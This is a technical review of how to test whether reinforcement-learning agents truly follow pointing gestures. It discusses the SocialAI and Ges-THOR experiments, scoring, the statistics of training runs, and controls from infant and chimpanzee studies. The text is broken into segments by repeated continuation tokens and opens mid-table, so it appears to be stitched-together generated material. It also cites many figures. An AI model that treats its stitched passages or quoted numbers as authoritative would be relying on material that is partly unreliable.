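| Kind of cue | The peer looks at the right box and keeps its arm down | Separate habits, directional rule |

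An agent that has learned to follow points only to boxes can do so in any layout or room, whoever is pointing. Success with a new layout, room or person therefore rules out only simpler policies, such as a memorised route. These tests are still useful because an agent that cannot find its way around new rooms will also fail with new objects there, for reasons unrelated to pointing. The SocialAI software generates a room for every episode, so the pointing agents' 95.2% success rate in training shows that they could handle new layouts.

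A wholly new object is a harder test than a new pairing because the agent also has to find out how the object works, so a failure is weaker evidence that it can't use the cue.

An agent could use either separate habits or a directional rule to respond when a peer points, but neither would be enough for it to know when to raise its own arm. An agent that successfully took over the pointing role must therefore have learned something more, though it might be copying what it has seen the peer do rather than inferring intentions.

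A new cue has to be one that the agent could work out, because even someone who fully understands pointing will not understand a word they have never heard. The cue must also be new to the agent. If the peer always looked where it pointed during training, gaze may not be a new cue, because the agent could have been following it all along.

When pointing is the only cue, a test needs a mistaken peer or an accidental arm movement, as in the earlier examples, to distinguish an agent that follows a directional rule from one that makes an inference about the peer. New rooms and new objects cannot distinguish the two.

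### Real gestures in unseen rooms

*Communicative Learning with Natural Gestures for Embodied Navigation Agents with Human-in-the-Scene* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) used recorded human gestures instead of a scripted peer. Its simulator, Ges-THOR, is built on AI2-THOR, which provides 120 furnished virtual rooms, 30 each of kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

Volunteers wore a virtual-reality headset that showed them the room and the target object. They guided the agent with whatever gestures they liked, while sensors recorded their body and hand movements. The agent received each recording as 100 time steps of 95 numbers each. It also received camera and depth images and the target's category, such as "chair". The category may not identify the target, because a room can contain several chairs.

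The researchers trained the agent with PPO. It could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 15 degrees or stop. To succeed, it had to stop within 1.5 metres of the target, with the target in view, in fewer than 100 steps. For each type of room, the researchers randomly chose 20 rooms for training, 5 for validation and 5 for the test. They trained separate agents for each type because the types have almost no objects in common.

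Some agents received no gestures. Others received a referencing gesture, which shows where the target is. A third group received a warning gesture, which the article calls "intervention". It signals that what the agent is doing is wrong, and it appears only when the agent faces more than 90 degrees away from the target. The table shows how often the agents' first stop was correct, averaged over the four types of room.

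| | No gesture | Referencing gesture | Warning gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rooms | 12.5% | 25.6% | 35.2% |
| Test rooms | 8.9% | 14.3% | 26.3% |

(The article also prints test averages of 9.9%, 13.0% and 23.8%, but these do not match its own figures for the four types of room.)

Referencing gestures raised the success rate by 13.1 percentage points in the training rooms and 5.4 in the test rooms. The new rooms were harder even without gestures, so part of the drop in benefit is probably due to navigation in general. In relative terms, the gestures doubled the success rate in the training rooms and raised it by about 60% in the test rooms.

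The averages hide large differences between types of room:

| Room type | Points added by referencing gestures, training rooms | Points added, test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Living room | −1.4 | −0.8 |
| Bedroom | 28.3 | 6.7 |
| Bathroom | 16.7 | 8.0 |

In living rooms, the agents did slightly worse with referencing gestures than without them. The same was true in the training rooms, where they succeeded only 4.9% of the time. They had not learned to use the gestures, so their test score is not evidence about transfer.

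Bedrooms account for about 70% of the overall shrinkage. The agents may have learned the 20 training bedrooms so well that they treated a posture as a label for a particular spot in a particular room, which would work very well in training but would not help in a new bedroom. The results do not test this explanation. Wu and colleagues also report one figure per condition with no spread across training runs, so some of the differences between room types may be noise.

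The advantage of referencing gestures also depends on how many mistakes the scoring allows. If the agents may stop as often as they like, those without gestures succeed in 40.4% of test episodes and those with referencing gestures in 38.0%. Living rooms account for much of this reversal, but the figures are still close when living rooms are excluded, at 46.0% and 48.0%. In unseen rooms, referencing gestures may have made the agents more selective about where to stop without leading them to many additional targets.

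This is less surprising given the agent's listed inputs, which include a recording of the person's posture but not their position in the room. To turn the posture into a direction, the agent presumably has to find the person in its camera image and work out which way they are facing.

### A warning that needs no interpretation

Warning gestures transferred much better, adding 22.7 points in training rooms and 17.4 in test rooms. But the agent does not need to interpret these gestures, because whenever one appears, the target is behind the agent.

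Suppose the agent keeps turning right while the gesture is visible. When the gesture stops, the target is about 90 degrees to the agent's right, so six more right turns of 15 degrees leave the agent roughly facing it. This policy would work equally well if the person waved or pointed the wrong way, or if a lamp replaced the person. In an example from the article, the agent behaves much like this, turning on the spot until the target comes into view and then moving forward.

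Wu and colleagues conclude that their agents can learn the underlying meaning of gestures. This is too strong for warning gestures, since the agents could have succeeded without distinguishing one gesture from another. Referencing gestures are a better test because the useful information is in the movement itself.

### New people

The Ges-THOR researchers divided the data by room and do not report a division by person, so the same volunteers may have gestured in both training and test rooms. The result is therefore not clear evidence of transfer to new people, even though the gestures came from volunteers with different habits. There were only ten recordings of the warning gesture, and the simulator picked one at random each time.

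A real test would leave some volunteers out of training. The best design would have four conditions: familiar people in familiar rooms, familiar people in new rooms, new people in familiar rooms, and new people in new rooms. Comparing these conditions would show how much of any drop in performance came from the new person and how much from the new room.

Human pointing varies enough to matter when choosing a test. In the motion recordings used in *Towards Context-Aware Human-like Pointing Gestures with RL Motion Imitation*, a right-handed actor pointed at 83 targets. The actor's right hand reached a higher peak speed than the left (1.8 metres per second against 1.5), and its gestures lasted longer (2.6 seconds against 2.1). Neither arm lined up exactly with the target. A directional rule that works perfectly with a scripted arm may therefore fail with a human one, and a rule adjusted to one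 person's errors may fail with another person.

### Changing only the pairing

The best model for an improved doors test comes from research on following instructions. In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow instructions to find or lift one of two everyday objects in a simulated 3D room. Finding an object meant going up to it and looking at it, and lifting meant holding it more than half a metre high for two seconds. If the agent found or lifted the wrong object, the episode ended without reward.

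The agent practised finding every object but lifting only some of them. When the researchers then told it to lift the others, it did so almost perfectly without further training.

This resembles the doors test, in which the agents had practised with doors and with points, but never with both together. In the study by Hill and colleagues, however, the agent had already chosen the held-out objects from a pair by following an instruction, and had lost its reward when it chose wrongly. The SocialAI agents had only seen a single door, in a room with no peer and no way to choose wrongly.

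The SocialAI software could run a test that is closer to the lifting experiment. It already includes points and colour words as cues, so an agent could train with both. In training, the peer would sometimes point and sometimes name a colour for the other five problems, but would only name the colour for the two doors. In the test, it would point at a door for the first time. The peer, the eye contact, the second door and the penalty would all be familiar. Success would then be evidence against the agent having learned separate habits, and it would be hard to attribute a failure to the agent never having needed a peer's help with doors.

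The result may also depend on the environment. Hill and colleagues taught agents to put objects on a bed, using three objects for this practice and holding out seven others that the agents had only lifted. They ran each version of the experiment with five agents:

| Environment | Success with held-out objects |
|---|---|
| Grid world, whole room seen from above | 40% |
| Grid world, view centred on the agent | 60% |
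| 3D room | 63% |

The tasks were the same in principle, and all three groups scored at least 93% in training. Centring the view on the agent accounted for most of the difference between the ordinary grid world and the 3D room. A control experiment suggested that hiding part of the room does not have this effect alone. The researchers think it helps that the agent always appears in the same place in the image.

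The SocialAI agents already see the room from their own position, so a view from above cannot explain why they failed with the doors, but their observations are much less varied than those in a 3D room. Ruis, Andreas and colleagues (2020), in *A Benchmark for Systematic Generalization in Grounded Language Understanding*, also used a grid world and found that neural networks struggled with new combinations of familiar parts. Results from grid worlds alone do not show that agents cannot learn general rules.

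### Whether five kinds of object are too few

The pointing agents had only five kinds of object from which to learn a general rule. With more kinds, the network should be more likely to learn such a rule, because it could learn the rule once instead of learning a separate habit for each kind.

Hill and colleagues tested how the number of words used in training affects an agent's ability to learn negation. The agent was in a room with two objects, and when told to "find a not box", it had to find the one that wasn't a box. The researchers varied how many words the agent practiced with "not", then tested it on words it knew but had never seen with "not".

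| Words practised with "not" | Accuracy in training | Accuracy with held-out words |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 40% |
| 40 | 97% | 60% |
| 100 | 91% | 78% |

After practice with six words, the agent followed its training instructions perfectly, but in the test it usually went to the object it should have avoided. The researchers suspect that it had learned "not box" as a name for the other objects it had practised with. After practice with 100 words, it did much better in the test, even though its training score was lower.

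Five kinds of object is close to the smallest number in this table, so the doors result does not show that pointing agents cannot generalise. But negation may need more examples than pointing does, and agents in the 3D room scored 63% with held-out objects after practising "putting" with only three, so a threshold found in one task cannot be assumed to apply to another.

More recent work suggests that some agents need a lot of variety in training. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares a planning agent called Skipper with a model-free agent, which, like PPO, learns how to act without learning to predict what its actions will do. Both generalised better after training on more tasks, but across 20 seeds, the model-free agent performed similarly to Skipper only when every training episode was a different task.

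More variety does not always help, though. *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which agents kept learning through a sequence of new task distributions. A little diversity in their earlier training helped them learn the new tasks, but a lot hindered them. This result concerns further learning rather than immediate success, so it matters most for tests that allow fine-tuning.

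Success with a new object is hard to interpret when an agent has trained on many others. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes one family of methods that give an agent a very large number of training tasks, in the hope that one of them will resemble the test. An agent that follows a pointing gesture to a cupboard after practising with 100 kinds of object may have learned a general rule, or it may treat the cupboard as a large box. Experimenters should therefore hold out some objects that work differently from anything in training, as well as some that are similar.

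To find out whether variety itself matters, researchers also need to keep the amount of training fixed. *Robot Generalization Beyond Volume* (2026) proposes a design for robots that keeps the number of training samples the same while varying the number of contributors, environments and objects. The design would test the robots with new objects, new environments, new tasks, and new combinations of task and environment.

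A modest version for pointing would be easy to run. Agents could train on two, three, four or five kinds of object for the same total number of episodes, and the experimenters could hold out each of the six kinds in turn. If the score on the held-out kind rose steadily with the number of training kinds, it would be worth building more kinds. If it stayed at 50%, the result would be harder to interpret, since even five kinds may be too few for any improvement to show.

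### Taking the partner's role

The SocialAI group's marble-passing experiment studied a larger step, role reversal. It followed a 2012 study in which Fletcher and colleagues had children and apes work with a partner on a two-role task. Children who had played one role mastered the other in fewer trials than children who had not, but apes showed no such benefit.

In the grid-world version, a fence divides the room, and the agents can see over it but not cross it. The first player pushes a marble to the right side, and the second pushes it on to a generator, which produces an apple for each of them. The researchers trained agents as the second player, then trained them further as the first player and measured how quickly they learned the new role.

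The control agents practised an asocial version of the task, in which the marble was already on the right side and there was no partner. They learned the same things about the objects as agents that had played the second role, but nothing about the partner's job. Untrained agents would have been a misleading comparison, because knowing how marbles and generators work would by itself speed up learning.

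The group ran two versions of the experiment, each with eight seeds. In one, the agents practised only with the marble. In the other, they also practised both roles in six other cooperative problems, for a total of 13 training environments.

| Version | Agents that had played the second role, compared with the asocial controls |
|---|---|
| Marble problem only | Learned the first role slightly more slowly |
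| 13 environments | No significant difference |

Neither version showed a benefit from having played the other role. (One caption in *The SocialAI school* says that the agents do show role reversal, but the word "not" seems to be missing, since it also reports that they learned no faster.) The researchers conclude that the extra problems made the agents less fixed in their first role but taught them nothing useful about the partner's.

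The result with 13 environments is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the control agents had also practised both roles in six cooperative problems. The comparison shows only that playing the second role with the marble added nothing to that experience. It does not show whether the other 12 environments helped, because both groups trained in them.

Another, simpler reason to expect no benefit is that the agent in the second role gets its reward by waiting and then pushing the marble. Knowing how the marble arrived would not earn it more apples. A child might notice how it arrived anyway, but an agent trained with PPO has little incentive to.

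### Learning to point

The equivalent test for pointing would put the agent in the peer's role, which the SocialAI software does not allow. Researchers who teach agents to point work on a different problem. In *Learning to Generate Pointing Gestures in Situated Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025, first published in a journal in 2023), Deichler, Wang and colleagues trained a simulated human body to point at given coordinates. The reward gave equal weight to moving like a recorded actor and to lining up the forearm with the target.

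The training data contained 52 pointing gestures toward targets in front of the actor. For the test, the researchers sampled 100 new target positions within the same region. In virtual reality, 39 people watched the figure point and chose which of three balls it was pointing at. They were right 95.5% of the time, compared with 33.3% expected by chance.

The new positions correspond to a new layout, the nearest kind of novelty in the table. When the researchers played back the recording whose target was closest to the new one, people chose the right ball 85.6% of the time. The trained agent clearly did better, but a policy that had only memorised examples could have passed most of the test. To check how new a held-out object is to an agent that follows points, experimenters could similarly replace the object's code with that of the most similar training object and see whether the agent then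 succeeds.

Deichler and colleagues gave the agent the target's position, so it never had to decide what to point at or whether anyone needed to know. Its success shows that reinforcement learning can produce accurate and readable gestures, but not whether an agent that has learned to follow points could use that learning to make them.

### A cue the agent has never used

The SocialAI experiments trained separate agents for points, colour words and hot-and-cold hints, and did not switch any agent from one cue to another. The researchers do suggest an experiment with such a switch, in which an agent would first learn to ignore misleading words from a peer that has not yet made eye contact. They would then replace the words with points and see whether the agent ignored those too. However, their agents did not pass the first stage.

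A simpler test might use an agent that already follows points well. The peer would make eye contact as usual, then walk over and stand beside the correct box with its arm down, so a rule about arms would not help the agent. If the agent still chose the right box, the experimenter would have to check that it had not just learned to open the box closest to the peer. It could easily have learned this if the peer usually stood near the correct box when it pointed.

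## Scoring the test

The SocialAI group scored the doors test by success rate, the share of episodes in which the agent ate the apple. But an agent has to do several things to get the apple, and a rate of 45.2% doesn't show which of them went wrong.

### From the cue to the apple

To get the cue, an agent that relies on the peer has to make eye contact and then have the peer's raised arm in view. It then has to use the right door before its 80 steps run out.

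Two agents can have the same success rate even if only one follows the peer's pointing. Suppose an agent that guesses uses a door in 90% of episodes and picks the right one in half of those. Another agent follows the point but often fails to finish, so it uses a door in only 50% of episodes and picks the right one in 90% of those. Both succeed in 45% of all episodes. An agent that rushes to the nearest door before the peer can point could get the same score.

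| Agent | Obtains the cue | Uses a door | Right when it uses one | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the point but often fails to finish | 100% | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Sees the point and guesses anyway | 100% | 90% | 50% | 45% |
| Rushes to the nearest door | 0% | 90% | 50% | 45% |

In general, if an agent obtains the cue in a share c of episodes,

success = c × u × a + (1 − c) × u₀ × a₀

In episodes with the pointing cue, u is the share in which the agent uses a door, and a is the share of those door choices that are correct. The same shares for episodes without the cue are u₀ and a₀. The share a is the best measure of whether the agent follows the cue. If a₀ is well above one half, the agent is getting the answer from something other than the cue.

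To calculate these shares, an experimenter needs to log four things in every episode:

- when the agent made eye contact, if it did
- when a pointing arm first appeared in the agent's observation
- which door the agent used, and when
- whether the episode ended with the apple, with the agent choosing to stop, or at the step limit

Counting wrong doors would be enough to distinguish the guessing agent, which opens the wrong door in 45% of episodes, from the agent that fails to finish, which does so in 5%.

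The preprint of *The SocialAI school*, including its appendices, gives only success rates for the doors test. Elsewhere, the group also plotted how often agents completed the introduction while training on imitation, and it plotted each run separately for training with hot-and-cold hints.

The agents succeeded in 45.2% of episodes, so their accuracy when they used a door could have been between 45.2%, if they used one in every episode, and 100%, if they used one in only 45.2% of episodes. Guessing is still the more likely explanation, because the agents rarely failed to finish in training. But they had not seen two doors and a peer together before, so they may have got stuck more often in the test.

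The step limit also affects the score. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, ran one algorithm on a standard control problem with limits of 200, 500 and 10,000 steps per episode. The shorter limits made its performance look better and less variable because they cut off the worst episodes. In the doors test, a short limit would instead make a slow agent look worse. Retesting the same agents with 160 steps would show whether they were slow or would never open a door.

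### Chance level

An agent that opens doors competently but chooses between them at random is right half the time, provided that each door is equally likely to be the correct one. Chance level is therefore 50% for accuracy, and also for success if the agent uses a door in every episode. If it uses one in only 80% of episodes, guessing yields 40% success, so a success rate of 45% is slightly better than guessing.

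An agent that chooses its actions at random does much worse. *The SocialAI school* included one in its tests of language models, which used simpler rooms and a limit of 15 steps. The random agent got the apple in none of the 10 rooms with one box and in one of the 20 rooms with two boxes. Even when a box is only one step ahead and one to the side, the agent has to step forward, turn the right way, open the box and eat the apple. If it chooses among four actions with equal probability, it does this without a mistake once in 256 attempts on average.

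Beating random actions therefore shows that an agent can operate the objects, but it may still be guessing between them. A score far below 50% is also hard to interpret. One of the language models, text-davinci-003, got the apple in every room with one box but in only 15% of the rooms with two. A competent guesser would do that badly about once in 800 such tests. The model may have had trouble reaching a box in the more complicated rooms or favoured the wrong one, and the success rate doesn't show which.

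### How many episodes to run

Suppose an agent's true accuracy is p, and the experimenter wants to distinguish it from 50%. The usual approximation for the number of choices needed is

n = ((1.96 × 0.5 + 0.842 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5))²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

| True accuracy | Choices needed |
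|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
| 60% | 194 |
| 70% | 47 |

An agent that uses a door in only half its episodes needs twice as many episodes to produce these choices. At 60% accuracy, for example, it needs 388 episodes.

Small tests give imprecise estimates of an agent's success rate. If an agent succeeds in 11 of 20 rooms, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 32% to 77%, so it could be guessing or following the cue most of the time.

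### Why the training run is the unit

Testing an agent on more episodes gives a more precise score for that agent, but it doesn't show what the training method usually produces. Patterson and colleagues compare an agent to an individual rat and the algorithm to its subspecies. To find out how well a subspecies learns mazes, researchers have to test several rats. Agents trained the same way also differ, because they start with different random networks and then have different experiences.

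If experimenters train k agents and test each on m episodes, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√((B² + p(1 − p)/m) / k)

where B is the standard deviation of the agents' true scores. Suppose B is 20 percentage points, p is about 50%, and eight agents each play 200 episodes. The standard error is then 7.2 points. Playing 2,000 episodes each reduces it only to 7.1, while training eight more agents reduces it to 5.1.

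The average can also hide an agent that learned what the experimenters were looking for. Suppose one of the eight pointing agents had scored 95% on the doors and the other seven had averaged 38%, the score they would get by guessing if they used a door in 76% of episodes. The overall average would be about the reported 45.2%. The standard deviation would be about 20 points, so the band of one standard deviation that the group plots around its averages would reach only to 65%, well below the successful agent's score.

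Something similar happens in real experiments. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and another algorithm on 59 simulated control tasks, with 100 runs per task. On one task, swinging up a pendulum, about 30% of the PPO runs failed, and these runs fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. Across all the tasks, only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a bell curve, and some had two peaks. These scores measure performance during training rather than transfer, so the percentages may not apply to the doors test. But they are a good reason not to assume that eight PPO agents all behaved like the average one.

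Eight runs may also be too few to include a rare success. Even if all eight agents had clearly failed, up to 31% of agents trained this way might transfer, since at that rate all eight would still fail 5% of the time. If 30 out of 30 agents failed, that limit would drop to about 10%. Small samples can also miss rare failures. Patterson and colleagues found that a different algorithm failed badly in roughly 5% of runs on one task. A set of 10 runs missed these failures about 60% of the time, and it took about 30 runs to estimate the average accurately.

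Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that studies typically used only 3 to 10 runs, largely because of the computing time required. Five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games can take over 1,000 days on a single graphics processor. The SocialAI rooms are far simpler, so 30 runs should be more realistic there.

### What to report

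A study with eight agents can easily report each agent's score. For larger numbers, Tanaka and Mahmood recommend plotting the learning curve of every run and highlighting the runs at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. Each highlighted curve comes from an actual agent, whereas an average of successes and failures may not resemble any agent.

Experimenters should retest any agent with an unusually good score, because a guessing agent can get lucky. If eight agents all guess and the experimenter tests each at the usual 5% level, there is an 18% chance that at least one will appear significantly better than chance. Retesting an agent on a few hundred new episodes takes little compute, since it requires no further training.

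The average still needs a confidence interval. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the existing scores and measures how much the average varies between them. In the doors test, the bootstrap should draw whole runs rather than single episodes, because the episodes of one agent are not independent evidence about the training method. The bootstrap can't make up for having too few runs. Agarwal and colleagues found that its intervals were too narrow with three runs, and Patterson and colleagues give an example in which 10 were too few.

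Readers also can't tell much about individual agents from a confidence interval for the average. In the example with one agent at 95% and seven averaging 38%, a standard 95% interval would run from about 28% to 62%. It includes 50%, so a reader might conclude that the agents were guessing, even though one of them had learned to follow points to doors.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarters of the scores and averages the rest. It works well for comparing algorithms across many tasks, but with eight runs on a single task, it would discard the two best agents, including the only one that transferred. Patterson and colleagues similarly object that it can hide failures.

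*The SocialAI school* marks statistically significant differences, apparently between the training and test scores. These confirm that the agents did worse on the doors, but don't show whether they did better than guessing. Agarwal and colleagues advise against relying on significance tests at all, partly because people often take a non-significant result as proof that there is no difference.

Finally, experimenters should test the agents on the held-out task throughout training and plot the results as a transfer curve. A single test at the end would miss an agent that follows points to new objects halfway through training, then loses this ability as it becomes more specialised. However, the best score on the curve tends to overstate transfer. If a guessing agent takes 20 tests of 100 episodes each, its best score will be about 59% on average. Agarwal and colleagues describe a benchmark on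 which one algorithm seemed better than another because its developers had reported its best score in this way. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deciding beforehand which point in training counts, or by choosing it with one held-out object and reporting the score on another.

### The generalisation gap and the gain from the cue

The generalisation gap is the success rate in training minus the success rate on the held-out task. For the pointing agents, it was 50 percentage points.

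A small gap between training and test scores can mean that the agents learned very little. An agent that guesses in both has a gap of zero. With hot-and-cold hints, the two collapsed runs lowered the training average to 71.4%. If those two also scored zero on the doors and the other six guessed, the gap would be 34 points. These agents would seem to generalise better than the pointing agents, but only because fewer of them had learned the training tasks.

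A large gap between training and test scores isn't necessarily bad. In the Ges-THOR experiments, referencing gestures raised the average score in both training and test rooms but widened the gap between them from 3.6 points to 11.3.

The gain from the cue is the success rate with the cue minus the success rate without it in the same task. It measures the cue's contribution more directly, but its maximum depends on how well the agent does without the cue. An agent that guesses competently without the cue can gain at most 50 percentage points with two doors and 75 with four. The gain can also be close to zero because the agent doesn't need the cue, as with the imitation agents that had memorised how their objects worked.

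One way to correct for this is to divide the gain by the largest gain possible. An experiment in *The SocialAI school* provides the ingredients. The agent could see an apple but earned a reward only if it ate the apple while the peer was not looking. The group compared this agent with one that could not see the peer and with one that had no peer in the room and was always rewarded. The ordinary agent did better than the one that could not see the peer, but worse than the one that had the room to itself. The group did not calculate the share of the possible gain, which would be

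(ordinary agent − agent that cannot see the peer) / (agent without a peer − agent that cannot see the peer)

The gain can be misleading if removing the cue also disrupts what the agent does next. Suppose an agent has learned to wait for a point and then open one of two doors at random, ignoring where the arm is pointing. It succeeds in 50% of episodes with the cue and in none without it, because it waits until the episode ends. Its gain is 50 points, the same as for an agent that follows every point and guesses when there is none. Accuracy after the point distinguishes the two agents, since the waiting agent is right only half the time.

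Measuring the gain also takes more episodes than comparing a score with a known chance level, because both success rates have to be estimated. An experimenter needs about 388 episodes in each condition to distinguish a 60% success rate with the cue from 50% without it, at the same power and false-alarm rate as before.

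## Controls that separate use of the cue from shortcuts

A score well above chance shows that the agent got information about the correct object, but that information may not have come from the pointing gesture. In SocialAI, for example, the peer walks into line with the correct box before it raises its arm, so an agent might learn to use the peer's position and ignore the arm. Psychologists who study infants and animals have dealt with this problem for decades, and most of their controls work for agents with little change.

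### Infants and a hidden toy

In the standard experiment, the object-choice task, the experimenter hides a reward in one of several opaque containers, and someone then indicates the right one. Behne, Carpenter and Tomasello (2005) used it with one-year-olds. As *The SocialAI school* describes it, an adult showed the child a toy, hid it in one of two boxes without revealing which, and pointed at a box. Fourteen-month-olds used the point to find the toy. *Chimpanzees follow human pointing when attention is engaged* (Melis, Rossano and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates in tasks like this of 64% for 14-month-olds and 77% for 18-month-olds, where guessing would give 50%. *Twelve-month-olds' comprehension and production of pointing* (Behne, Liszkowski and colleagues, 2012) reports that most 12-month-olds succeeded too.

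An infant could do this by searching wherever there is an outstretched finger. The control described earlier, in which an adult absent-mindedly inspected her wrist, is evidence against that explanation.

A good control keeps the movement the same and changes only whether the adult is communicating. In *One-year-olds' understanding of nonverbal gestures directed to a third person*, Graefenhain, Behne and colleagues also had the adult point for an assistant while the infant watched. This separates whether a gesture is meant for someone from whether it is meant for the infant, which the usual experiment changes together.

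### Near the hand or along the arm

In many experiments with apes, the pointing hand was right next to the correct container. In *Comprehension of novel communicative signs by apes and human children*, Tomasello, Call and Gluckman had the communicator hold her hand directly above the correct container with the finger pointing down. An animal that searches the container nearest the hand will do well in such a task whether or not it understands pointing.

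In 1997, Povinelli and colleagues tested whether chimpanzees followed the direction of a point or just chose the box nearest the finger. The chimpanzees had learned to search where a human extended a finger to within a few centimetres, but according to MacLean and Hare (2015), they no longer did so reliably when the human pointed from a metre away. *The linguistic roots of natural pedagogy* gives a fuller account of what seems to be the same research. Seven chimpanzees practised until they followed the experimenter's points very accurately. When the researchers increased the distance between finger and box, five fell from 100% to chance. Two still did better than chance, so the researchers ran another experiment with all seven, in which the direction of the point and its nearness indicated different boxes.

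| Position of the experimenter or finger | An animal that follows the direction | An animal that goes to the nearest box | The seven chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finger equally far from both boxes | Right | Guesses | Guessed |
| Experimenter closer to the wrong box | Right | Wrong | Wrong |

The chimpanzees behaved exactly as the nearness rule predicts. Three-year-old children were right from the first trial.

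The result with the experimenter near the wrong box is the more informative of the two. The new arrangement could confuse an animal into performing at chance, but consistently choosing the wrong box requires a rule. Such a rule also accounts for the two chimpanzees that had seemed to pass, because at the greater distance the finger was presumably still a little closer to the correct box.

Other studies fit this explanation. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* cites a review by Miklósi and Soproni in which all species of great ape did poorly when the hand was 20 centimetres or more from the target, and suggests that apes may interpret a closer point as the start of a reach. It also describes an apparent exception in which the human turned to face the correct bucket while pointing. The apes may have just moved around to see his face. Chimpanzees failed in a similar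 set-up where the experimenter pointed without turning her body.

Nearness also mattered for long-tailed macaques. In *Seeing the Experimenter Influences the Response to Pointing Cues in Long-Tailed Macaques*, whether a human, a doll or a stick pointed made little difference, which suggests that the monkeys' success depended little on reading anyone's intentions.

Dogs generally do better than apes at this task. They often succeed on the first trial, according to *Dogs (Canis familiaris), but Not Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes), Understand Imperative Pointing*, so they cannot have learned the response during the experiment. Researchers disagree about whether domestication or experience with people explains dogs' success.

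### Chimpanzees that were not paying attention

Melis and colleagues argued in August 2026 that the field has misread the apes' failures. They think a chimpanzee looking for food often misses the gesture because it pays little attention to people unless they might compete for the food.

Nine sanctuary chimpanzees chose between two boxes 150 centimetres apart, one of which held the tools for getting grapes out of a third box. The chimpanzee's key stuck in whichever box it tried, so it had only one choice, much like the SocialAI agent. The experimenter squatted midway between the boxes and pointed with an arm across her body, so that her hand was not much closer to one box than the other. Each chimpanzee had 12 trials in each of three conditions.

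| What the experimenter did | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Pointed, looked at the box, called the chimpanzee's name and made food grunts | 73% |
| Pointed and looked at the box | 53% |
| Looked at the box and made food grunts | 46% |

Only the 73% figure was significantly above chance. Trial number had no significant effect, so there is no sign that the animals learned the response over the course of the trials.

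The evidence for individual animals is weaker than the article suggests. Three of the nine were clearly above chance in the condition with the name and grunts. The article counts six by including three more that chose correctly in 9 of 12 trials, for which it gives a one-tailed probability of 0.037. The correct probability of getting 9 or more right by guessing is 0.073.

At the group level, the experiment is good evidence that chimpanzees can do more than go to the nearest hand. The animals in the 1997 research had practised with points so close to the box that they could always choose correctly by nearness. Their failure probably reflects what that practice taught them rather than the limit of what a chimpanzee can learn. The same applies to agents, which depend even more on their training.

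In the experiment by Melis and colleagues, a chimpanzee that simply heard its name, looked up, and went where the arm was directed would have done just as well as one that understood the experimenter's intention. The results therefore don't support their further claim that chimpanzees understand cooperative communicative intentions once someone has their attention. The experiment lacks a condition with absent-minded pointing, in which the experimenter could call the chimpanzee's name and grunt, then extend a finger while inspecting her wrist.

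### Controls for a pointing agent

Experimenters can run all of these controls on an agent, along with some that would be impossible with an animal. The SocialAI agent receives information about the peer as a list of numbers, so an experimenter can change the number for the arm without changing the peer's position or gaze. The network's connections stay fixed during the test, which rules out learning from one trial to the next.

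The table shows what each type of agent would do with two boxes, the kind of object it knows best. The last column adds a shortcut like the chimpanzees', on the assumption that the peer usually stood near the correct box in training.

| Control | (a) Habit per object | (b) Directional rule | (c) Inference about the peer | Opens the box nearest the peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the cue: the peer takes up its usual position but keeps its arm down | Guesses | Guesses | May guess, or work it out from where the peer stands | Usually right |
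| Randomise it: the peer points at either box, regardless of the apple | Follows the arm, 50% right | Follows the arm, 50% right | Follows the arm, 50% right | About 50% right |
| Reverse it: the peer points at the empty box | Follows the arm, always wrong | Follows the arm, always wrong | Follows the arm, always wrong | Usually wrong |
| Set direction against nearness: the peer stands by the empty box and points at the far one | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
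| Move the arm without addressing the agent | Follows the arm | Follows the arm | Disregards the arm | Opens the nearest box |
| Let the peer be wrong, in a way the agent could work out | Follows the arm | Follows the arm | Corrects for the mistake | Opens the nearest box |

None of these controls distinguishes separate habits from a directional rule, because they use boxes, which are familiar to the agent. To tell the two apart, the experimenter has to repeat the controls with a held-out object, such as the doors. An agent with separate habits would then guess in every control.

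The simplest control is to remove the pointing gesture. If the peer still walks into line with the correct box, however, an agent can use the peer's position instead, so the experimenter has to keep the peer in a neutral spot to test whether anything else in the room reveals the answer. An agent may also wait indefinitely for a point that never comes, which lowers its success for reasons unrelated to the information in the gesture.

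Randomising and reversing the cue avoid this problem because the arm still goes up. Together they also show how much of an agent's success comes from the arm. Suppose the agent always opens a box. It follows the arm in a share f of episodes, uses some other giveaway in a share l, such as a slight difference in how the software encodes the correct box, and guesses in the rest. Its success rates are then

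valid points: (1 + f + l) / 2

random points: (1 + l) / 2

reversed points: (1 − f + l) / 2

The success rate with valid points minus the rate with reversed points is f. Twice the rate with random points, minus 1, is l. Here are three agents that all succeed 95% of the time in ordinary episodes:

| Agent | Valid points | Random points | Reversed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the arm (f = 0.9, l = 0) | 95% | 50% | 5% |
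| Uses both equally (f = 0.45, l = 0.45) | 95% | 72.5% | 50% |
| Uses only the giveaway (f = 0, l = 0.9) | 95% | 95% | 95% |

With reversed points alone, the agent that uses both sources looks as though it is guessing. (The demonstrator-following agent in the next section faced a similar reversal, with a demonstrator that led it the wrong way.)

The peer walks into line with whichever box it points at, so in these figures its position is part of the cue. To separate position from pointing, the experimenter has to test the agent with the peer standing nearer one box and pointing at the other. It also helps to check the training episodes first, which is impossible with a chimpanzee's past experience. If the peer stood closer to the correct box in only half of the episodes, the agent could not have gained anything by choosing the box nearer the peer.

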